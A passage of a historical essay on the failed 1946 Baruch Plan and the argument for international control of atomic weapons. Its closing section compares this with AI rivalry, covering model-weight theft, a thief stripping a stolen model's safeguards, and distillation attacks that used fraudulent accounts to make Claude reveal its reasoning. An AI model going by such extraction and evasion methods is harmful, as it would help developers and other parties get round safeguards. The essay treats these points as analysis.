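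This seems right if a great power seized plants, but it is less clear for smaller offences. If a government kept inspectors out of a single laboratory, other governments would probably not go to war over it, and might want the Security Council to order a penalty well short of war. A veto could block that penalty, and a series of minor obstructions might eventually hide a serious one. Baruch's position had some practical value, but hardly enough to justify making it the centre of the dispute.

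Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch left himself little room to compromise by telling the American public that the veto was the central issue. The Canadian delegate had supported Baruch's view of the veto in June but advised the Commission not to spend too long on procedure before its members had agreed on the system itself.

The Soviet government had more reason than most to care about the veto, since the United States and its supporters had a comfortable majority at the United Nations. Without the veto, that majority could have found the Soviet Union guilty and lawfully punished it. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international control organisation to be American in practice.

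### From Molotov's speech to the December vote

The Soviet position changed in the autumn, although not on the order of steps. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through cables between Stalin and Molotov. On 12 October Skobel'tsyn wrote to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

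Molotov arrived in New York in October 1946 and made conciliatory remarks, which led American officials to expect a mild speech. On 29 October he attacked the plan before the General Assembly as a device for preserving the American monopoly, and called Baruch conceited. He warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs, "and perhaps something else". He also called for general disarmament. Baruch had wanted to include disarmament in the American plan, and its absence let Molotov claim the idea for the Soviet side.

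American delegates replied that Molotov's proposals contained no international control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add permanent control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. Molotov also accepted that the inspectors' daily work should not be subject to the veto. The two sides now agreed that there should be inspectors, who could make ordinary decisions by majority vote. They still disagreed about who should own the plants, whether the ban should come first and whether a great power could veto its own punishment.

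On 5 December, without waiting to explore how significant this movement was, Baruch submitted his terms for the Commission's final report, which was due at the end of the year. Gromyko stopped taking part in the discussions on 17 December, saying he needed more time to study the terms.

Kihss (1946) described the last session in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, for the New York Herald Tribune. Gromyko, speaking in English instead of his usual Russian, said that removing the veto would contradict the Charter. He called Baruch's claim that only governments planning a violation could want a veto "light-minded." He asked the Commission to go through the American proposals item by item and to begin preparing a ban immediately. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses to show how much the members otherwise agreed on, but decided not to press it. Baruch moved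 to adopt the whole report.

Ten members voted in favour: the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted at 3.27 in the afternoon on 30 December 1946. A cable sent that day by the Australian delegation confirms the date and the result. The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December, which was the report's deadline and the date of the letter sending it to the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe wrongly place the vote in the Security Council, which had only 11 members, while the ten votes and two abstentions match the Commission's 12. The difference matters because no member had a veto in the Commission. The Soviet Union could block the plan only at the next step, in the Council, where its veto power was enough to make the ten votes useless.

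The report partly answered Acheson and Lippmann's argument. It recommended that no state should be able to veto its own punishment, but it also said that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence under the Charter, a right they could exercise without a Council vote. It also answered the question Baruch had left open in June by proposing that the Commission, which had a reliable American majority, should decide when each stage was complete.

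The Security Council discussed the report in February 1947 and asked the Commission for another the next month. By then, in the Department of Energy's judgement, the Baruch Plan was a dead letter. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records the Council's debate on the Commission's third report in June 1948. The two sides still disagreed about whether prohibition or controls should come first. In a directive of November 1948, summarised in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Moscow told delegates that production quotas were useless unless governments first prohibited atomic weapons. The Commission stopped work at the end of July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, but the General Assembly did not formally dissolve it until January 1952.

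### Baruch's terms and American confidence

One explanation blames Baruch for adding threats to a generous plan and giving the Soviet Union an easy excuse to refuse. Summerscales reports that Soviet officials had been cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report but rejected Baruch's version immediately.

Baruch certainly made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but it is much harder to show that the original plan would have succeeded. *Pravda*'s complaint about the stages would have applied equally to that plan. Gromyko rejected even the separate parts of Baruch's proposal, most of which came from the board. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that the Soviet government was not interested in the plan and wanted to pursue its own policies without "any interference or control from the outside". If his account was honest, the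 plan would have failed however politely it was presented.

American confidence better explains why Baruch offered so little. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes him as saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". Groves had told officials to expect a monopoly of up to twenty years. Many also believed the United States could stay ahead after the monopoly ended, perhaps by building a hydrogen bomb.

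The American government's conduct did not match its case for international control. It argued that no nation could keep a monopoly on the bomb, but its negotiators behaved as if the American monopoly would last long enough for them to wait for the Soviet Union to accept their terms. The scientists had persuaded the government to propose control but not to hurry. If Baruch had expected the monopoly to end sooner, he might have been more flexible. He might equally have been less willing to give up the bomb if he thought that a hostile country was about to have one.

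### Stalin's decision to build a bomb

Stalin had ordered a full-scale programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his terms. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko conclude in their history of the bomb and the origins of the Cold War that he was fully committed to it from then on. He did not seem to fear an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or make up the difference with his army. He also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the talks, but warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its atomic monopoly, so they needed a reasonable-sounding alternative.

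Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". This was a late recollection from a man who had spent his career defending Soviet policy, but he had little reason to lie on this point. In his next sentence, which is less often noticed, he said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The remark therefore describes a man who did not believe the United States would ever carry out its side of an agreement, and who acted accordingly, rather than one who would have refused any offer.

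The scientists' own argument helps to explain his attitude. Their forecast of a short monopoly gave the United States a good reason to make a bargain while it was ahead, but it also gave the Soviet Union a reason to wait until it had caught up. In 1946 the Soviet Union could only accept stages set by the Americans, while by 1949 it would be negotiating as an equal. The case for independent rediscovery also weakened the American offer, since it implied that the Soviet Union could work out the same knowledge itself.

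### Espionage and the early Cold War

News of the Canadian spy ring broke a month before Baruch's appointment. In the same weeks the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his speech about an "iron curtain" across Europe. The United States and the Soviet Union were already quarrelling over Poland, Romania and Germany. Truman's decision to cancel Lend-Lease may have strengthened those on the Soviet side who preferred to act alone.

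Historians disagree about how much the spying contributed to the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Katherine Sibley as arguing that it undermined American trust, and Gregg Herken, whose history of the monopoly they rely on most, as arguing the opposite. American officials did not yet know about Fuchs or Hall, so the most damaging theft cannot have influenced them in 1946. It may have influenced Stalin slightly, because his agents had already supplied much of the technical information that the United States was offering to disclose in the early stages. The offer was therefore worth less to him than Baruch supposed.

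The wider hostility probably did more harm. Any staged plan requires each side to believe that the other will carry out the later steps. In 1946 neither government believed this. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of that year both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Baruch and his colleagues wanted the public to blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed.

### Transparency and security

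Even if both governments had been sincere, they would have faced a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) and that Zaidi and Dafoe apply to this case. To trust an agreement, each side must see enough of the other to know that it is not cheating, but what it sees may also help it to attack or to gain some other military advantage. An agreement is possible only if some amount of inspection can show whether a side is cheating without giving the other side too great a military advantage.

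In 1946, any inspection thorough enough to detect violations would probably also have exposed military secrets. A hidden mine or separation plant might be anywhere in the Soviet Union, so inspectors would have needed to travel almost everywhere, and Baruch asked for free access for all the Authority's qualified staff. They would have seen railways, arms factories and air bases, and learned how badly the war had damaged the country. This information would have been valuable to the American air force, which had atomic bombs but lacked good maps of its targets. A thorough inspection of the United States would also have revealed how few bombs it had.

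The problem also helps to explain why it was so hard to settle whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Inspection would have been much less dangerous to the Soviet Union if the United States had already destroyed its bombs, but the United States could not safely destroy them until inspection worked. A compromise might have advanced both in small steps. Yet even the first useful Soviet step, opening the country to inspectors, was large and irreversible, because the Soviet government could not take back what the inspectors learned.

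Some of the difficulty was technological. Summerscales notes that satellites, seismic stations and air sampling later let countries monitor each other's nuclear activities from a distance, which eased a deadlock that had lasted for decades. Baruch had none of these on the scale he needed.

### Overdetermined failure or missed chance

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, so removing one cause would not have changed the result. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have been enough. Success would have required a much more drastic change, such as a Soviet Union content to be a junior partner, or two countries with roughly equal forces. They mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

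Baruch's manner and his fixation on the veto affected how the talks failed more than whether they did. American confidence made it unlikely that anyone would test the Soviet position with a better offer. Stalin's determination to build a bomb and the conflict over inspection come closest to explaining the failure on their own, and Soviet sources now provide fairly good evidence of that determination.

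The case for a missed chance is stronger for the period before June 1946. Historians who make this case tend to share a criticism Oppenheimer made at the time. He called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer blamed American leaders for relying on UN committees that had no real power instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly, and for preaching openness while guarding their own secrets. Bohr and Stimson had both urged a direct approach while there was still time. When Byrnes finally raised the subject in Moscow, the Soviet government's willingness to cooperate surprised him.

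A direct approach was still possible in late 1946. On 20 November a Soviet deputy foreign minister reported to Stalin that the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, had spoken of Truman's interest in atomic control and hoped to see Stalin when he returned from the Black Sea. But Smith had written to Washington the day before that the Soviet Union would not abandon its "own gigantic atomic research project". Lindsay had reached a similar conclusion after talking to Sobolev, and thought even a halt in American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection.

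The American government never made that offer, so nobody can be sure that Lindsay was right. He was judging from one conversation, and he worked for Baruch. The United States would have given up little by agreeing to a halt in 1946, when it was producing very few bombs, and the offer would have removed *Pravda*'s best argument. If Stalin had refused, American officials would have had much better evidence that he wanted a bomb more than an agreement. Accepting would still have required him to let inspectors look for Kurchatov's reactor. Oppenheimer did not claim that better diplomacy would have overcome this obstacle. In January 1948 he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer" to the question of why the negotiations had failed.

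## Whether international control was the only alternative

If the scientists' argument was sound, the failure of the talks left the world with no way to avoid atomic war. As numbered premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Other countries will have atomic bombs within a few years.
2. No defence against these bombs exists, and none is likely.
3. A race to build them favours surprise attack and will end in atomic war.
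4. Therefore only international control can protect anyone.

The conclusion can be false even if the claims about rediscovery and defence are both true. Two countries may be unable to stop each other's bombs and still stay at peace, because neither is willing to lose its cities. The argument therefore depends on the claim that an arms race ends in war. That claim is a prediction about how governments behave, and the scientists had much less authority on that than on fission. The argument also depends on the assumption that no other policy could stop the race or make it safe.

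Some of the project's scientists had made the claim about war in 1944 in the Jeffries Report, a study of the future of atomic energy to which Fermi and Franck contributed. Sokolski, in *Early International Nuclear Controls*, quotes its comparison of a world with atomic bombs to two men in a room 100 feet square. If they have only their fists, the man who attacks has a slight advantage, but if each has a machine gun, the attacker is sure to win. He wins because a dying man cannot shoot back, but a country can keep its bombs in many places, so some may survive the first attack.

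### Retaliation

Oppenheimer assumed much the same in November 1945, when he called the bomb "a weapon for aggressors". The Yale political scientist Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, answered that this was true only if the attacker had no need to fear retaliation. A government that expected to lose its own cities hours or days after destroying its enemy's would gain little by going first. A good chance of retaliation, or the attacker's belief in one, would be enough, because "the prediction is more important than the fact." Brodie wrote that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, would now have almost no useful purpose except to avert them.

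Brodie credited the economist Jacob Viner with first suggesting that surprise might matter less than people assumed. Viner published his paper in January 1946, and the American Philosophical Society reprinted it in 2024 as *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations*. According to a Stanford outline of the paper, Viner agreed with the scientists that secrecy could not keep other countries from making the bomb. But he expected governments to spread out their atomic weapons, which would reduce the advantage of striking first. He thought peace might depend on diplomacy among the great powers.

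Brodie thought deterrence would require preparation. He wanted the United States to spread its retaliatory force over many remote reservations, underground as far as possible, with its own communications. The force's commander would be free to strike back once he was certain that atomic bombs were falling on the country, even if the government no longer existed. Brodie also expected deterrence to have limits. An aggressor might use the general horror of atomic war to blackmail weaker countries, as Hitler had done with the fear of ordinary war. If a major war broke out anyway, each side would fear that the other was about to use its bombs, and might use its own first.

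The Franck committee had already given reasons not to rely on retaliation, including the chance that an enemy would hide bombs in American cities. Others argued that the victim might not know whom to strike. Brodie found this "almost too preposterous to be worth answering", because serious hostility would come before any attack and the world had only two or three first-rank powers. His answer was reasonable for 1946, but it weakens as more countries acquire bombs.

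In the late 1950s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a better case against easy confidence in deterrence. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he criticised the common belief that a handful of hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter anyone. Even if a country dispersed its bombers to ten places and put them in extremely strong shelters, he argued, few of their bombs were likely to reach their targets after a massive attack. Sokolski's evidence suggests that American forces had been vulnerable for years. In September 1952 a tornado damaged 76 heavy bombers at one Texas base, and Sokolski thinks that in 1953 an enemy could have destroyed the bomber bases with scores of weapons. In a version of the same article, Wohlstetter called deterrence "neither assured nor impossible" and said that it would take sustained effort.

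Brodie pointed out that if every country gave up its bombs under international control, one that secretly kept or built some would have a monopoly unknown to the others. He thought few situations could be more disastrous, so any system of control would need almost perfectly effective safeguards. If several countries had bombs, however, one that hid a few extra would gain little.

He did not oppose control. He thought it too early to predict that international organisation would fail, noted the favourable reception of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and denied that a purely military solution could be adequate. Sokolski is more critical of the planners of 1946. In his view, they mistakenly played down deterrence and defence, which encouraged such intense fear of the Soviet Union that agreement on any controls became impractical. The planners did fear a surprise attack, but Stalin would still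 have objected to foreign inspectors even if they had worried less.

### Staying ahead and spreading out

Groves preferred to keep the American lead. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he and other opponents of international control thought the United States could give up the bomb only once the world had outlawed war and could enforce the ban, which they did not expect to happen.

The scientists replied that a lead is of little use if the weaker side can still do unbearable damage. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1953, Oppenheimer wrote that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not "in any deep strategic sense" offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. Brodie had written in 1946 that having more bombs would make relatively little difference to a power that would still suffer incalculable destruction. Their argument undermines the case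 for staying ahead but gives no special support to international control, because if numbers matter so little, a country can also deter a stronger rival without matching it.

By then the scientists no longer agreed that control was the only answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* describes three schools of thought that Robert Gilpin identified in a 1962 book. The "control" school kept seeking international agreement. The "finite containment" school, which included Oppenheimer, accepted that the United States needed bombs to contain the Soviet Union, but was reluctant to build ever more powerful ones and opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The "infinite containment" school, which included Teller and Lawrence, thought the arms race was unavoidable until the two countries settled the political differences behind it.

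City planners took up dispersal, which the Franck committee had considered as a way to gain time. Some proposed "ribbon" cities, much longer than they were wide, and others proposed clusters of small units several miles apart. Brodie showed that an attacker could overcome dispersal by using more bombs. One well-aimed bomb could largely destroy a city three miles square, and it would take three if the city were rebuilt as a strip nine miles long and one mile wide. The two extra bombs would cost far less than moving the city. Brodie added that New York, rebuilt as a ribbon one mile wide, would be as long as Pennsylvania. Some planners put the cost of dispersal for the whole country at $300 billion, more than the American economy produced in a year.

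He did favour a smaller programme. The government could move the few industries that an atomic war would immediately require, rearrange essential services and prepare shelter in the countryside for people fleeing the cities. He hoped that this would protect the ability to retaliate and so make an attack less likely, though it would not protect the cities.

### World government

Some scientists thought that atomic control did not go far enough. A country that had given up its bombs but kept its army could still go to war, and would then have a strong reason to build bombs again. Brodie thought a system for suppressing bomb production would almost certainly collapse if a major war began. Whichever side then built a stock of bombs first would be strongly tempted to use them before its enemy caught up. So even a control agency that worked perfectly in peacetime might only delay an atomic war.

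Four scientists at Oak Ridge concluded that nations had to give up war along with the bomb. According to Inkstick's account of their papers, they wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics, most American or British, to ask how to establish a world government and whether to found it at once or let it develop from the United Nations. More than 100 replied over the next year. The organisers believed that every nation must hand over its external sovereignty, including the power to declare war and to keep an army. Scientists at Oak Ridge also wanted to replace the United Nations veto with a system of world law "from which no state is exempt".

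Groves would have agreed with supporters of a world federation that the bomb could not safely be abolished until war was, but he thought abolishing war was unachievable, while they thought it necessary. Their main difficulty was the Soviet Union. A government that refused to admit foreign inspectors was unlikely to place its army under foreign command. A federation without the Soviet Union would have been an alliance against it, and forcing it to join would have risked a civil war, perhaps with atomic bombs.

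The scientists relied heavily on public education to overcome such resistance. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein announced in Princeton in 1946 (Mian, Prager and von Hippel 2021), saw no possibility of control except through the public's "aroused understanding and insistence". That was a sensible way to influence Congress, but Soviet citizens were not free to insist on anything their government opposed.

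### Bargaining with a short monopoly

International control and world government both required Soviet consent. But the scientists predicted that the American monopoly on the bomb would be short, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to wait for better terms.

An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose that Soviet leaders valued a settlement between equals at 100, and being attacked or coerced by the United States before they had a bomb at 0. If they put the chance of attack or coercion at 5 per cent, waiting would be worth 95, or 85 after subtracting 10 for the burden of building the bomb. They would then reject an American offer that they valued at 80, even if Americans thought it generous. A shorter American monopoly would leave less time for an attack, so the 5 per cent would fall and the United States would have to offer more to get an agreement.

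A bargain was still conceivable, because both countries might gain by avoiding the cost and danger of an arms race. But the United States would have had to offer nearly as much as it would later concede to an equal. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, argues that Truman lost some bargaining advantage by committing the United States to international control in late 1945, before the Soviet Union had conceded anything.

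The United States could also have tried to make waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union, as several people proposed. The military analyst George Eliot wanted to threaten Soviet nuclear plants with atomic bombing unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. In 1947 the political theorist James Burnham recommended subversion, followed if necessary by air strikes. Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

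The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war in order to secure an agreement, as part of a plan for global peace. One person who heard him speak remembered him going further and saying that only an American nuclear attack, before the Soviet Union had the bomb, could prevent a far worse war later. One listener's memory is not strong evidence that Russell recommended an attack.

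Advocates of preventive war could accept all of the scientists' premises. If the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, no defence existed and the arms race would end in war, it might seem better to fight while only the United States had atomic weapons. The more Americans believed the scientists' forecast of a short monopoly, the stronger this case became. Zaidi and Dafoe think that American overconfidence about the lead may have reduced enthusiasm for war, and that good intelligence on Soviet progress might have increased it.

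Apart from the moral objection, there were strong practical objections to a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where to aim them. The Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe in response. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that such a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies. Bombing also would not have destroyed what Soviet physicists knew. If independent rediscovery was as easy as the atomic scientists said, the United States would have had to occupy the country or bomb it again whenever it rebuilt its plants.

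### The record since 1949

The scientists were right that the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most, would get the bomb, but their forecast was much too pessimistic about countries in general. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has them. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have had the scientists and industry to build a bomb but never did. South Africa built a few and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

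The claim that there is no defence has also held up fairly well. Several countries have missile defences that might stop a small attack, but none can expect to stop hundreds of warheads from a major power.

The scientists correctly predicted an arms race, and it went further than most people had imagined. The world's arsenals reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. About 12,000 remain, nearly nine-tenths of them American or Russian. But the scientists' argument depended mainly on the premise that an arms race would lead to nuclear war. That has not happened in the 77 years since the first Soviet test, though it has come close more than once, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

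In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a training scenario that looked like a full-scale Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

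These were mistakes that might have led one side to fire because it believed it was under attack or that war had already begun, whereas the scientists had feared calculated surprise attacks. Brodie's commander was supposed to retaliate only when he was certain bombs had hit the country. But once missiles could arrive within half an hour, both governments also prepared to launch before the first explosion, for fear of losing the weapons they needed to retaliate. Missile submarines later reduced this pressure. Brodie had anticipated their advantage when he wrote that an aggressor could not plot a fleet at sea on a map.

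### What took the place of the 1946 design

Governments did not rely on deterrence alone. By the early 1950s some of the original planners were asking for much less than international ownership. In January 1953 a State Department panel under Oppenheimer suggested reducing stockpiles and bomber fleets until neither side had to fear a sudden knockout. Sokolski reports that the panel estimated the Soviet Union might need anywhere from 600 to 15,000 bombs to destroy the American economy beyond recovery.

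That December President Eisenhower presented his Atoms for Peace programme to the United Nations, offering countries help with nuclear energy under safeguards far looser than those proposed in 1946. Sokolski attributes the looser safeguards to a new idea of the threat. The board had worried about a country with a few bombs, whereas Eisenhower's officials worried about a stockpile large enough for a knockout blow. His disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, said in 1957 that a government might divert enough material for twenty, forty or even fifty large bombs without the inspectors' knowledge. Stassen did not think this would be disastrous, because other countries' weapons would deter that government from using its bombs. Sokolski objects that this reasoning paid too little attention to small arsenals, which could have crippled the American bomber bases or set off a wider war.

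Four partial substitutes for the 1946 design developed over the following decades.

| Substitute | What it kept | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 | International inspectors, accounting for nuclear material, and help with peaceful uses | International ownership of mines, separation plants and reactors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | A binding promise by most countries not to build bombs | Equal rules for all, since five states may keep their weapons while they negotiate on disarmament, and automatic punishment |
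| Export controls, which supplier countries tightened after India's 1974 test | The attempt to stop bombs at the materials and equipment | A single international authority, and the consent of the buyers |
| Security guarantees, mostly American | The common security that Bohr thought countries would need before they made concessions | Any aim of abolishing the bomb, since the guarantees rely on it |

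The inspection system closely resembles the one that Lilienthal's board rejected in 1946. National governments own the plants and may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and inspectors check that they divert nothing to weapons. Some of the board's fears came true. Iraq belonged to the treaty while it ran a secret bomb programme, which inspectors uncovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But the board was too pessimistic in expecting such a system to give no reasonable security at all. Most members appear to have kept their promise, and inspectors now have far better tools than were available in 1946.

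It is hard to say how much each substitute contributed. Some countries probably never wanted a bomb, so inspections did little to keep them from building one. American security guarantees seem to have influenced South Korea and Taiwan, which had both begun weapons work and stopped under American pressure. The threat of losing American protection may have influenced them as much as the promise of it. In these cases deterrence helped limit the spread of the bomb, so it was partly a means of control as well as an alternative to it.

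Countries have also carried out preventive attacks on a smaller scale. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The idea of international ownership survives in a narrower form. According to the Federation of American Scientists, people still periodically propose that several countries share control of uranium enrichment or plutonium separation. These proposals cover the step that most worried the board, but not the mines or the existing bombs.

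### Sound deterrence or good luck

The absence of nuclear war is some evidence that deterrence works. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals for four decades and fought several wars through allies, yet avoided a direct war. In the Cuban crisis both leaders backed away from steps that might have led to one, and fear of retaliation is the most obvious reason. Many people in 1945 would have thought this outcome very unlikely.

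But there is only one history to judge from, and the absence of nuclear war since 1949 could be luck. If the risk had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 77 years would have been about 2 per cent. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent it would have been 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, 93 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the scientists' more alarming expectations, but it is not enough to determine whether the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. A constant risk of 1 per cent makes nuclear war more likely than not within 70 years.

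The near misses provide some further evidence, but people interpret them in opposite ways. Defenders of deterrence can argue that officers and leaders hesitated because they knew how disastrous a mistake would be, and that safeguards improved after the false alarms. Sceptics can reply that nobody had planned for Arkhipov or Petrov to intervene, and that another officer might have acted differently. Both arguments have some merit. Fear of retaliation discourages deliberate attack, but it does much less to prevent a war that begins with a false alarm, and readiness to retaliate quickly makes such a war more likely.

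Other things may also have kept the peace, including the memory of the Second World War, stable alliances and the small number of nuclear states. If deterrence worked partly because only a few governments had to practise it, the controls on the spread of the bomb also helped to keep the peace. The success of deterrence among nine states would also be weak evidence of how it might work among thirty.

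International control would have had its own risks. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, a government might have seized the plants on its territory, and one that cheated successfully might have gained the hidden monopoly Brodie described. Nobody can put a yearly probability on these dangers, so we cannot judge from the record since 1949 whether control would have been safer than deterrence. The scientists' claim that *only* control could protect anyone was too strong. They had better grounds for the weaker claim that a world relying on retaliation would remain in danger of a catastrophic mistake.

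## Which parts of the argument apply to AI models

The scientists of 1945 had to guess how soon other countries would catch up with the United States. People who study AI can measure how soon companies catch up with each other, because rivals release comparable models every few months and anyone can give them the same tests. The results support the scientists' first premise, that a lead will be short, at least as well as the history of the bomb does. The other premises are harder to apply to AI.

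Ord studied the bomb partly for what it might teach about AI, as did Zaidi and Dafoe, and none of them expects history to repeat itself. Ord points out that the world was on the brink of total war when the bomb projects began and is not now, and that companies may now do much of the work that national programmes did then.

### What an AI developer might protect

An AI company trains a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of chips, which adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights and the software that runs them make up the working model. A developer may also want to protect its training methods, data and compute, meaning the chips and processing power it uses to train and run models.

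| What the developer has | Nearest atomic counterpart | What a thief would gain | How a rival could get it without theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A finished bomb with its fissile material | A working model, given chips to run it on | By training its own model, or downloading an open-weight one |
| Training methods | Weapon design and know-how | A shorter route to its next model | From published research, its own experiments or new recruits |
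| Training data | None that is close | Better material for training its own models | By collecting data, paying experts or using another model's outputs |
| Compute | Separation plants and reactors | Little, since a data centre is hard to carry off | By buying, renting or making chips |

A rival can catch up by theft, by distillation (training its model on another model's outputs), by downloading weights that a developer has released, or by independent research. The atomic scientists' argument relied on independent research.

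Ord's history suggests that good researchers can miss things that look simple afterwards. In 1940 Soviet physicists considered only reactors that mixed the uranium evenly with graphite or heavy water, and they concluded that these would need enriched uranium. In 1943 Soviet spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. The physicists needed little more than this news that it could be done. They tried other layouts and almost immediately found the right one, with lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice.

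Ord compares paying for the first bomb to bidding in an auction where even the losers pay. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built, so later programs no longer risked paying for a weapon that might prove impossible. An AI company similarly reduces the risk for its rivals whenever it sells a model with a new ability. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's detailed reasoning, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and described how it had trained it. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of also learning from its models' outputs, which makes this weaker evidence of independent research.

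### Stolen blueprints and stolen weights

The knowledge that Soviet spies copied was a small part of the bomb's cost. By Ord's figures, Los Alamos and the other research accounted for about 8 per cent of American spending. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which spies could not steal, accounted for 80 per cent. Ord adds that these figures understate the value of the research, because few scientists were good enough to do it.

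A rival that stole a model's weights would avoid the expense of training it. The developer has already paid for the chips, the electricity and the failed attempts. The result is a computer file, and even a trillion weights take up only one or two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. By contrast, a government whose spy had stolen every blueprint for Oak Ridge would still have faced years of construction.

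The thief would need suitable chips, but far fewer to run a model than to train one. Running a model that someone else has trained can cost very little. For its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt cost about $46 with one open-weight model and $1.19 with another.

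Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the skill to train the next model, because the weights reveal little about the choices and failed experiments behind them. If the developer brings out a better model six months later, the thief is behind again and has to steal that one too or do its own research. Know-how therefore still protects a developer's future models, as it protected American plants in 1945, but it does not protect a finished model. In the meantime, the thief could remove the stolen model's safeguards and use it to write training material for its own models, with no one limiting or monitoring that use.

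Developers might not be able to stop a determined state from taking their weights. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to attack them and described five levels of security, the highest of which was meant to withstand most operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that no developer could reach that level at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

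Little public evidence has appeared since then. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, introduced stricter security for the weights of a new model. The measures were meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that targeted the company specifically. This is what one developer was prepared to claim at the time, and its defences may have improved since.

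The lack of a publicly known theft would be weak evidence that none had happened. The Manhattan Project had a remote laboratory, armed guards and the backing of a wartime government, but its officials still learned that Fuchs had been a spy only years after he left.

Attackers also have better tools than they had in 2024. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In their tests, the strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack. Kimi K3 averaged 17 but completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and an AI company should be much harder to break into. Defenders can also use these models to find their own weaknesses, so the new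 tools will not necessarily help thieves more than defenders.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is more contentious, though it may break only the terms of service.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's account, some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces useful training material. The companies bought access through resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. MiniMax held over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released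 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

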